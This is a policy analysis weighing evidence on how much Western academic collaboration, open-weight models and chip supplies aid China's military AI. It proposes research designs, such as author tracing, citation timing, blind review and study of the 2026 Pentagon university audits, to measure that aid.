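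Chinese developers no longer need an American model to start from. In 2025 about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organizations mentioned DeepSeek, according to Reuters findings reported by Taiwan News (2025). Reuters also found military work that used Alibaba's Qwen models, as The Decoder reports. That February the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that could carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometers an hour. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, which carries the Reuters text, says DeepSeek powers it. Communist Party officials promoted the vehicle in press statements, which are better evidence of what they wanted to advertise than of how it performs in the field. Norinco, DeepSeek and the defense ministry did not answer Reuters' questions, according to DroneXL (2025).

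Chinese models are now close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (research group Epoch AI, October 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity. Neither estimate includes the stronger models that American companies have built but not released.

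These gaps roughly limit how much time one kind of material aid could save. A PLA office that wants software to summarize foreign news or write code can download a model about as good as the best one available to American customers a few months earlier. A university partner that only helped it reach that general level sooner would save it only months. Few university laboratories could offer even that, because companies train nearly all of the largest models.

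Downloadable models are good substitutes for foreign help with decision support and text analysis, but poor ones for help with sensors and the coordination of real vehicles. An open model does not come with submarine recordings, the PLA's sonar or a safe place to test the model. Private vendors can do some of this specialized work. They won 764 of the AI-related PLA contracts in CSET's data, nearly seven times as many as the Seven Sons.

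Computing hardware also has sources outside the university. In July 2026 The Wire China compared Nvidia's list of more than 120 partner companies in China with Chinese procurement records. At least 23 of the companies had won bids since 2022 to supply organizations that were on the Entity List or had military ties. The buyers included five of the Seven Sons and a PLA unit, and the average contract was worth about $250,000. Some tenders specified Nvidia chips or equivalents, but the records do not show that every deal included them or that the winners delivered. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that companies in the network do not necessarily receive its products, and that China has millions of domestic chips, "more than enough for every military use".

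If the suppliers did deliver, these universities could get American-designed computing power without an academic partner and would have less need for time on a foreign laboratory's machines. They would still depend on foreign technology. If the US government stopped resellers from supplying them and domestic chips proved inadequate, access to a partner's computers in California or Munich would matter more than it does now.

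### When American partners withdrew

Aghion and colleagues tested how well substitutes work by studying Chinese scientists whose American partnerships became harder to maintain in 2018. In November of that year, the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a program against economic espionage that it ended in early 2022. Many of its cases concerned scientists who had not disclosed Chinese posts or income, and few involved charges under the espionage law. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, had begun its own investigations in August 2018. The study treats all the new restrictions of 2018 as one shock.

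The study compares two groups of researchers in China, chosen by their work from 2008 to 2012. The first group, of 23,662, had relied heavily on American coauthors and had no European ones, while the second, of 17,858, had relied heavily on Europeans and had no American coauthors. Researchers counted as relying heavily if they were in the top tenth on an index of how much foreign coauthors contributed to their papers, which gave more weight to papers with more citations.

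Aghion and colleagues measured how each group's output changed after 2018 and subtracted one change from the other. As an invented example, suppose yearly citations rose by 14 per researcher in the European-linked group but by only 10 in the American-linked group. The estimated effect of the shock would be a loss of four citations per researcher a year. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the growth of Chinese science. This works only if the groups would have changed by the same amount without the shock, so the researchers adjusted for field, seniority and earlier productivity. Without those adjustments, the two groups often moved differently even before the shock. As a check, the researchers repeated the exercise with a false date of 2010 and did not find the same break.

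The loss came to about 6 percent of citations and 9 percent of papers in top journals. The total number of papers fell by only about 1 percent, which could be chance. The American-linked researchers found new coauthors as readily as the other group did, but those coauthors had weaker publication records. Citations from other Chinese scientists also fell, so a loss of interest among Americans could explain only part of the drop. Finding new coauthors therefore preserved the quantity of research much better than its quality.

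After 2018 the American contribution to these researchers' papers fell by about 7 percent, and by 14 percent in top journals, so most of the collaboration survived. The 6 percent loss therefore doesn't measure the effect of losing every American partner. The decline in top-journal papers was about four times as large as the Americans' share of the authorship would suggest. If two Americans leave a four-person team, counting by share of authorship removes half a paper, but the whole paper may never appear.

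The losses were also uneven. Yearly citations fell by about 13 percent among the researchers who had been most cited before the shock and by about 6 percent in the middle third, while the least cited third published no fewer papers. Losses depended on the Americans' role too. In many fields, the last author listed is the senior scientist who guides and funds the project. Chinese researchers who had mostly relied on Americans in that position lost 23 percent of their top-journal papers, while those whose American coauthors had usually been listed in the middle, among the supporting contributors, lost almost none. In 2017 Americans held only middle positions on about half of all American-Chinese papers, so a large part of the collaboration may have been easy to replace.

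However, computer scientists often list authors alphabetically, so Aghion and colleagues left them out of this comparison. Their finding about senior partners is plausible for AI, but they did not test it in that field.

Estimating the effect on the whole country requires a stronger assumption, that other Chinese researchers were harmed in the same proportion as those in the sample. Under that assumption, Chinese scientists published about 60,000 top-journal papers in 2021 instead of 72,000. The upward trend still continued, and Aghion and colleagues call the aggregate effect relatively modest. They also note that Li and Wang found a considerably smaller effect in a study with a similar design.

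*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that scientists in China cited American research less as tensions rose. According to the South China Morning Post, it found no sign that using less of this research had lowered the average number of papers these scientists published. This conflicts less than it may seem to with the study by Aghion and colleagues, which also found little change in the number of papers. *Building a Wall Around Science* also compared researchers who had cited American work with researchers who had cited British work, so it studied the effect of reading less American research more than the effect of losing American partners. Together, the two studies suggest that Chinese scientists can use less American research without publishing less, but that losing an American partner makes their best work worse.

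Both studies concern a break with the United States while most other countries stayed open to collaboration. In 2022, the Seven Sons' leading partner countries after the United States were Britain, Australia, Singapore and Canada. A Beihang group that replaces a colleague in Texas with one in Manchester has not shown that it can manage without foreign collaboration. If the United States and its allies withdrew together, it would presumably hurt China more, but nobody has measured the effect because this has not happened.

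### Organizations on the Entity List

*The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration* (Lu and Xiao, 2025) is a preliminary study of the defense universities themselves, which makes it more relevant than studies of Chinese science in general. Lu and Xiao collected more than 350,000 papers from the Seven Sons. Joint papers with Americans fell sharply after 2019, but the universities evidently still found partners, since their papers with other Chinese institutions and with other foreign countries kept growing through 2023.

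The study does not establish that the Entity List caused the change. The list did not include all seven universities until 2020, after the decline had begun, and the United States was tightening visas for their students and staff in the same period. The study's trends are more reliable than its totals. Lu and Xiao count 203,112 papers that the Seven Sons led with American partners, which would be about four-fifths of all the papers those universities led. That share is incompatible with Murphy's data, and the figure looks like the number of domestic papers instead. Lu and Xiao have not yet studied research quality, where Aghion and colleagues found most of the damage.

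*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), compared 182 Chinese firms affected by the Entity List with similar unaffected firms. The affected firms then produced fewer and less-cited patents, and the whole decline occurred among firms that had previously worked with American inventors. This fits the view that American collaborators were hard to replace. But the list also restricts goods and software, and firms with American collaborators may also have depended more on American equipment.

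That sample did not include universities. Firms that started with more patents lost less, whereas in the results for scientists, the most-cited lost more. A large firm can move engineers between projects, while a leading scientist may have only a handful of equals worldwide. Strong defense universities resemble both, with big budgets and many staff but also a few groups at the forefront of their fields, so it is unclear whether their strength makes foreign partners less necessary or harder to replace.

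*The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, however, examined companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that those added to the U.S. Entity List increased both their research spending and their patent applications. Sanctions may have pushed them to develop replacements for restricted technology, but a company can also file more applications without inventing anything better, especially if it wants to show the government that it is becoming self-reliant.

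### From lost citations to a delayed weapon

These effects on papers and patents do not show an effect on the PLA. Aghion and colleagues sampled scientists in fields from agriculture to physics, most of whom have no known connection to weapons. Citations measure how useful other scientists find a paper. An adjustment that lets a radar ignore birds might be valuable to an air force but attract hardly any citations, and secret work attracts none. For some PLA uses, such as a reconnaissance drone, a method slightly worse than the state of the art may be good enough, and another Chinese group may supply it.

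Ending collaboration could even help the PLA. A robotics professor who loses an American partner and their joint projects might take more money from an arms conglomerate. The professor's citations would fall while the PLA gained. No study has checked how often this happens.

The loss of citations does not measure the delay to a missile or a drone. The American-linked researchers together lost about 92,000 citations a year, roughly a third of the amount by which China's total had been growing annually, or about four months of growth. Because the loss was spread over thousands of scientists, it could delay one military project by years and most others not at all.

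Those who favor restrictions can still make a good argument that restrictions would delay China. They need to show only that foreign help helped China build a system sooner, not that China could never have built it alone.

The value of an early result depends on the rest of the project. Suppose a foreign partner helps a Chinese group finish its tracking software in March instead of September. The PLA gains six months if the drone that will carry the software has been ready since January, but nothing if the drone does not pass its flight tests until December. The time saved by several early results also does not necessarily add up. A laboratory that hears about every advance three months before publication is still only three months ahead after ten advances, unless each one allows it to start the next sooner.

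A lead of a few months in software usually matters little in peacetime, because rivals catch up and better versions replace old ones. During a war or just before one, it could decide whether a system is available. A lead in recognizing submarines might last much longer, because recordings of submarines are scarce and the other side cannot quickly change how its boats sound.

A second reply is that China's abundant home-trained talent is partly a product of earlier foreign ties, so it is poor evidence that those ties never mattered. The Microsoft laboratory that produced ResNet opened in 1998, and its alumni included Alibaba's chief technology officer, Baidu's president and the head of technology strategy at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, according to MacroPolo. A student today who never leaves China may still work for people who learned their trade from a foreign employer or at a foreign university.

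This reply is convincing about past collaboration but much weaker about collaboration today. The people trained in those years now teach others, and ending a partnership will not take away what they know. Past collaboration may have advanced China's AI by years, but ending collaboration now would set it back by only months. One could reasonably conclude from the same facts that universities helped in 2005 and that a ban in 2027 would achieve little.

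The third reply is that access to equivalent papers does not replace working with a person. The work of Chinese researchers who had depended on senior Americans became worse even though they could still read the published literature, which supports this reply. It does not prove that they missed the Americans' unwritten know-how, because a senior partner also brings grants, equipment and a name that journal editors recognize. Losing any of these could keep a group out of a top journal without making its engineers less skilled.

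### Copying a weapon and copying a model

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) give a more general reason to doubt that China can easily obtain what it lacks. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, they argue that modern weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves a latecomer much time. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new Dreadnought battleships fairly quickly because its shipyards and steelmakers already had most of the necessary skills. China's attempt to match the American F-22 fighter has gone much more slowly, despite its spying and huge industrial base, and engines have been especially difficult. Such an aircraft has many parts that affect one another, and much of the knowledge of how to make them work together is held by experienced teams and isn't recorded in drawings that a spy could steal.

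The argument does not hold for published algorithms with working code or for AI models released for download. A copy of Llama or Kimi takes an afternoon to download, is identical to the original, and works without the people who trained it.

The argument that public material is not enough is much stronger for a complete military system that contains AI than for an AI model alone. A swarm of drones has airframes, batteries, cameras, radio links and software, and a change to one can cause problems in the others. If the radios slow down when forty aircraft transmit at once, the planning software may use positions that are two seconds old. Engineers find such faults by flying the swarm, and they still have to do so if they download the model.

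If complex systems are hard to copy, China cannot count on finding a ready substitute for everything its foreign academic partners know. But a joint paper or a year's visit is also unlikely to give China a complete system. Defense companies, military laboratories and test ranges hold most of the knowledge the Gillis describe, and a foreign professor of control theory may never have worked at one. Such a professor mainly offers a better component, such as a planning algorithm, which is the easiest part of a system to find elsewhere.

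A few university laboratories are different because they build and test whole machines. A laboratory that had flown groups of drones in bad weather for ten years would know a lot about the faults that appear only outdoors, and a Chinese partner might need years of its own flying to learn the same. Foreign help would be hardest to replace in such cases, although Chinese companies that fly large numbers of drones may already have the experience.

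## What evidence would settle the question

The two sides disagree mainly about quantities, so a few more alarming or reassuring examples are unlikely to persuade either of them. The four questions that define material aid can be turned into a rough estimate, with one number for each:

months of aid per project = chance passed × chance absorbed × chance used × months saved

"Chance passed" is the probability that a project gave the Chinese partner something non-public. "Chance absorbed" is the probability that the partner could then use it, and "chance used" is the probability that it then reached a military system. "Months saved" is the average head start in the cases that reached a military system, compared with what China would have done without the project.

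This is a bookkeeping device, not an established method. At a May 2025 workshop, Tam Dao of Rice University said there is no mathematical formula for research security risk (National Academies, *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education*, 2025). Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, distinguishes a judgment of how serious a risk is from a calculated probability. Most of the debate over defense universities has produced judgments.

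The numbers below are invented. With the middle guess for every term, 1,000 joint projects yield four cases in which non-public knowledge reaches a military system. Each case saves three months, for a total of 12 months. The last column gives the range of totals when one term varies across its range and the others stay at their middle guesses.

| Term | Middle guess | Range | Months of aid per 1,000 projects |
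|---|---|---|---|
| Chance passed | 40% | 20–80% | 6–24 |
| Chance absorbed | 50% | 30–90% | 7–22 |
| Chance used | 2% | 0.1–10% | 0.6–60 |
| Months saved | 3 | 0.5–12 | 2–48 |

Doubling any term doubles the answer, so the most uncertain term adds the most uncertainty to the result. In this example, that term is the chance that the knowledge reaches a military system, where the high guess is a hundred times the low one, followed by the number of months saved. In total, 1,000 projects would save the PLA about one day if all four low guesses are right, and 72 years, spread over many different systems, if all four high guesses are right.

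Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose half the Chinese partners are strong groups that absorb 90 percent of the help they receive but save only one month when they do. The other half are weak groups that absorb 10 percent but save five months when they do. Multiplying the simple averages, 50 percent and three months, gives 1.5 months saved per project in which the Chinese partner received help. The correct figure is 0.7 months, because the groups that absorb most of the help save less time from it.

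### Following the authors

The most direct way to learn whether knowledge from joint AI papers reaches military systems is to check whether the papers' Chinese coauthors also appear in PLA contracts and military patents. C4ADS, a nonprofit that traces illicit networks, lists public Chinese records that could help, including procurement portals, military production licenses, patents, academic articles and court files. Contract award notices normally name the winning organization and not its engineers, so patents, which list inventors, would be more useful.

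Matches between joint authors and military work mean little without a comparison group. Fedasiuk and Weinstein found that the vast majority of China's civilian universities have at least some connection to the defense industry, so many authors would have links to military work even if they had never worked with an American. A study would need to compare each joint author with a researcher of similar seniority in the same subject, ideally in the same department, who has no foreign coauthors.

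If collaboration helps the PLA, defense university researchers who publish with foreign academics should move into military work more often than similar researchers who don't, and their later military projects should address the same specific problems as the joint papers. If collaboration adds little, both groups should move into military work at similar rates, or the military work should predate the joint papers.

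Many engineers can share a name such as Wei Zhang when it is written without Chinese characters, and false matches would exaggerate the military's presence. Universities may also send abroad their best people, who would have won military projects anyway. A study could also miss military links, because someone who enters classified work may stop publishing and appear to have left research.

The patent data for such a study exist. *Chinese Sputnik Moments?* assembled almost 14 million domestic Chinese patent publications and found that fewer than one in ten patents in critical technologies involve an inventor with US experience. That is a useful base rate, but it is not specific to military patents.

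*Research Security with Chinese Entities Continues to Trouble U.S. Institutions* (2026), by Datenna, a company that sells intelligence on Chinese technology, used a cruder method that matched universities instead of people. Beihang worked on American-funded projects about drone swarms and moving targets. It then received patents on related subjects in 2024 and, that October, won a contract from a state-owned electronics conglomerate for software that recognizes targets in a drone's camera images.

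This sequence is weak evidence. Datenna credits Beihang with at least 1,000 patents that have defense applications, so a search for drone patents after almost any date would find some. The joint work on moving targets also seems to be the University of Michigan paper, which is about where to search, not how to recognize objects in images. In Datenna's other example, hydrogen engines at Northwestern Polytechnical University, there is one contract on record before the joint research and one after. Datenna itself thinks the partnership probably formed because the university already had the expertise.

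### Tracing citations and dates

Citations could show whether Chinese military engineers use joint research more than similar research from abroad. Researchers would pair each joint paper with a foreign paper from the same year, on the same problem, with no Chinese coauthor. They would count how often patents and papers from the PLA and the arms conglomerates cite each. Critics of collaboration would expect the joint papers to be cited more often and sooner. Those who doubt that collaboration helps the PLA would expect little difference once the coauthors' citations of their own work are excluded.

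Even a large difference in citations would mostly measure use of the published text. Engineers may hear of a paper earlier because a colleague wrote it, which saves them only the time needed to find it. A missing citation is no better as evidence, because an inventor who learned a technique in conversation has nothing to cite, and China keeps its national defense patents secret.

Comparing the dates of patents and papers would be more revealing. Participants in the National Academies workshop suggested looking for "excess simultaneity", or more duplicate discoveries than one would expect. Suppose a Chinese arms company applies for a patent in March on a method that a joint paper first makes public in September. The company cannot have taken the method from the published paper. It may have learned the method from the paper's Chinese coauthor, but that coauthor may also have invented it. Separate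 AI groups often reach the same idea at about the same time, so researchers would first have to measure how often this happens between groups that have no contact.

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, are building a tool for this kind of search with a $300,000 National Science Foundation grant that runs from September 2025 to August 2027. According to the *EAGER* grant summary, the tool will connect grants, papers, patents and researchers' changes of employer to look for "leakage paths", such as a foreign patent that closely resembles federally funded work. The team will improve it partly by using simulated misuse.

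The difficulty will be false alarms. If 20 of 20,000 projects had leaked, and the software caught all 20 but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, investigators would have about 200 false leads and 20 true ones. The software could be a good way to choose what to investigate, but the number of projects it flagged would not measure how much the projects had aided the PLA.

### Comparing universities that lost partners

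Researchers can estimate how many months collaboration saves the PLA by studying what happens when it stops. Aghion and colleagues did this for Chinese science in general, and the same approach could work for military AI. A study would compare Chinese laboratories that lost a foreign partner with similar ones that kept theirs, before and after the partnerships ended.

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) is a possible model. It compared technology fields that American restrictions affected with fields they did not. American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in the affected fields relative to the others, while applications from other countries and from Chinese inventors did not fall significantly. Patent applications mainly show where companies want legal protection, so the military study would need to measure a different outcome, such as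 the time between the first public paper on a method and the laboratory's first PLA contract to apply it.

If foreign partners matter, that delay should grow at the laboratories that lost them, especially in sensing and control, where substitutes are scarce. Otherwise, those laboratories should keep pace or recover quickly.

A count of contracts would probably be too noisy. The Seven Sons won 114 AI-related contracts in two years, or 57 a year, and chance would commonly move that number by seven or eight. A decline of 10 percent, or about six contracts, would be indistinguishable from chance variation. The PLA's budget and priorities also affect the count. A private vendor may take over work that Beihang loses, so the study has to track the capability as well as the university.

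### Blind review

Engineers who have built sensing or control systems could estimate how much more a coauthor gets from a joint paper than someone who only reads it. They would review a random sample of joint AI papers, mixed with similar papers by foreign authors alone, with names, institutions and funders removed. For each paper, they would judge what a competent reader would still lack and how many months it would take to obtain it. Another team would try to reproduce some of the results from the text. The foreign authors would also say, in confidence, what code, data and advice they had shared.

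Critics would expect many papers to have large gaps that the partners filled in private, while skeptics would expect papers that a good group could reproduce in weeks and few private exchanges that mattered. Reviewers who recognize a famous laboratory's work could be biased in either direction. The wording of the questions also matters, because an imaginative engineer will nearly always say yes when asked whether a method "could" have a military use.

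A random sample would also provide the missing estimate of how often projects lead to important transfer. Finding none in 300 projects would rule out frequent help but not rare help, because the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Strider counts more than 23,000 publications in all fields with PLA-affiliated institutes since 2017, and 1 percent of those would be about 230.

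Dao described FBI briefings that are a small step in this direction. Academics attended classified sessions, commented on research security problems and offered their own examples. He likened the process to peer review. This is a sensible way to improve the FBI's understanding of research, but academics who offer examples of a problem are not a random sample.

### Errors to avoid

The most common error is choosing only alarming cases. The House committee illustrated about 1,400 papers with nineteen case studies, but readers can't tell from those nineteen how many of the other papers resemble them. Universities can make the opposite error by choosing only harmless cases. When the University of Detroit Mercy ended its partnerships with Chinese universities, its president said that they had covered only undergraduate teaching from publicly available material, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Eastern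 Michigan University to cut ties with Chinese colleges amid lawmaker push*. That may well be true, but it doesn't show what happens in a shared robotics laboratory.

Contact alone also does not show that knowledge was transferred. AMAC, an advocacy group for older Americans, acknowledges that the Air Force institute's study of foreign contacts with 98 Chinese military laboratories does not try to link any collaboration to a weapon. But AMAC argues that China's great progress in drones and AI over roughly the same period is hard to ignore. China's research spending, number of engineers and domestic AI industry also grew in that period, and the timing is equally consistent with each of these explanations.

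The mistake skeptics are most likely to make is to treat finding no public evidence of help to the PLA as proof that there was none. How much such a finding shows depends on how often real help would leave a public trace. Suppose, for illustration, that one case in ten does. If ten projects had helped the PLA, there would be a 35 percent chance of finding no trace of any of them, so finding nothing would not be surprising. If fifty had helped, the chance would be only 0.5 percent, so finding nothing would be strong evidence against that many. The calculation assumes a proper search. When the PLA has removed records or a website blocks foreign visitors, finding nothing is hardly any evidence of innocence. It isn't evidence of guilt either, because harmless projects also leave no trace of military use.

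### What intelligence agencies could add

Intelligence agencies can use sources that scholars can't, such as intercepted messages, defectors and captured equipment. They may know of cases in which an American laboratory's code turned up in a Chinese system. Alexander Angert of the FBI told the National Academies workshop that the US government was aware of Chinese efforts that included unauthorized sharing of research data before publication and early access to grant proposals. His account is good reason to think that non-public material sometimes reaches China. He did not say how often this happens or whether any of the material was used in a weapon.

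The other public official material mostly concerns risk and compliance. An August 2025 counterintelligence bulletin lists AI among the fields that foreign actors target. According to Mondaq's *Foreign Influence In Higher Ed*, the bulletin's two examples of illegal failure to disclose ties to foreign recruitment programs are a West Virginia University professor who did research in China while supposedly on parental leave and a Harvard professor convicted of lying to federal authorities. Neither example, as described there, involves a PLA system. The Pentagon's inspector general has put a redacted copy of a classified report, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025), in its public reading room. The report evaluates the department's safeguards, so even the full version may contain little about what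 the PLA gained.

Agencies could release more information without exposing a source. The most useful figures would be how many joint projects they had examined, how many they believed had passed on non-public knowledge, and how many had led to that knowledge reaching a military system, with separate figures for AI. The number examined is essential because thirty confirmed cases out of fifty projects would suggest that transfer is far more common than thirty out of ten thousand would. Agencies could also publish histories of cases in which the Chinese equipment is now obsolete, and let outside scientists with security clearances check the rest.

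Secret evidence also has limits. Counterintelligence officers investigate suspicious projects, so their cases are not a random sample. An agency that recognizes an algorithm in a captured drone may be unable to tell whether the engineer learned it from an American colleague or from the published paper.

### The 2026 audits as a test

American universities are now ending enough partnerships to make a comparison possible. On August 17, 2026, the Department of War announced that it had ordered 30 institutions to review their ties with organizations on the Section 1286 list, assess whether those ties had exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, and report by August 31. In October the department announced that the audits had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to Military Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026).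 Some of these actions were precautionary and involved organizations not on the list.

The universities' reports may be more useful as evidence than the closures. If done properly, they describe what each partner had access to, which is the best available evidence on whether any partner obtained anything non-public. But two weeks is very little time to reconstruct years of cooperation, and a university that could lose its federal funding has little reason to describe old lapses in detail.

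The number 80 is hard to interpret because the department has not said what the actions were. The publicly known ones include a good deal of teaching. Virginia Tech will close its joint undergraduate program with Xidian University after this academic year instead of in 2029, according to The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* (2026). The University of North Carolina ended a study-abroad program with Fudan. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Research-Security Audits at 30 Academic Institutions* lists MIT and Berkeley, but also the much smaller Drake and Bryant. Closing one laboratory that tests drones might affect Chinese military AI more than closing eighty exchange programs.

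For a proper study, the department would have to tell researchers, in confidence if necessary, which Chinese laboratory and staff each terminated relationship involved, its subject and dates, and what the partners had shared. The researchers could then compare Chinese laboratories that lost a partner in 2026 with similar laboratories, preferably at the same university, whose American partners were not among the 30.

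That comparison group is flawed because the Pentagon did not choose the 30 at random and many other universities had already left. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents college presidents, said that most of its members had moved away from listed partners after the first list appeared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026). The Pentagon's ban on funding work with listed institutions also affects universities outside the 30. The ban dates from fiscal 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions* (2026). The earlier departures could still help. The University of Michigan, for example, announced its break with Shanghai Jiao Tong in January 2025. If Chinese laboratories consistently slowed down a year or two after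 their own break, regardless of its date, a single event in 2026 could not explain the pattern.

Joint papers do not reliably show when a partnership ended. Virginia Tech told the Pentagon that its active collaboration with Shandong University stopped in 2019 and that recent joint publications came from earlier work.

Changes in chip rules and Chinese funding will bias the result in opposite directions. If a laboratory loses its American partner and its supply of advanced chips in the same year, its work may slow for lack of chips, and collaboration will look more important than it was. Extra Chinese funding could make collaboration look less important by paying for staff and test equipment that replace what the partner provided. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) cites OECD data showing that Chinese research spending has reached the American level, with both above $1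 trillion. Chinese military researchers can also learn from the outputs of American AI models, a channel the audits do not cover.

Researchers can better distinguish the effect of losing foreign partners from the effect of chip restrictions by comparing laboratories with similar budgets and computing needs. Control theory is a good place to start because much of it runs on ordinary computers, so chip restrictions should matter less. If the control laboratories that lost partners fell behind those that kept them, chips would be an unlikely explanation. The study would need several years of results, since even a small PLA contract comes well after the research behind it. It would also need a record of each laboratory's work before the break, so someone should save the Chinese award notices and laboratory web pages before they disappear.
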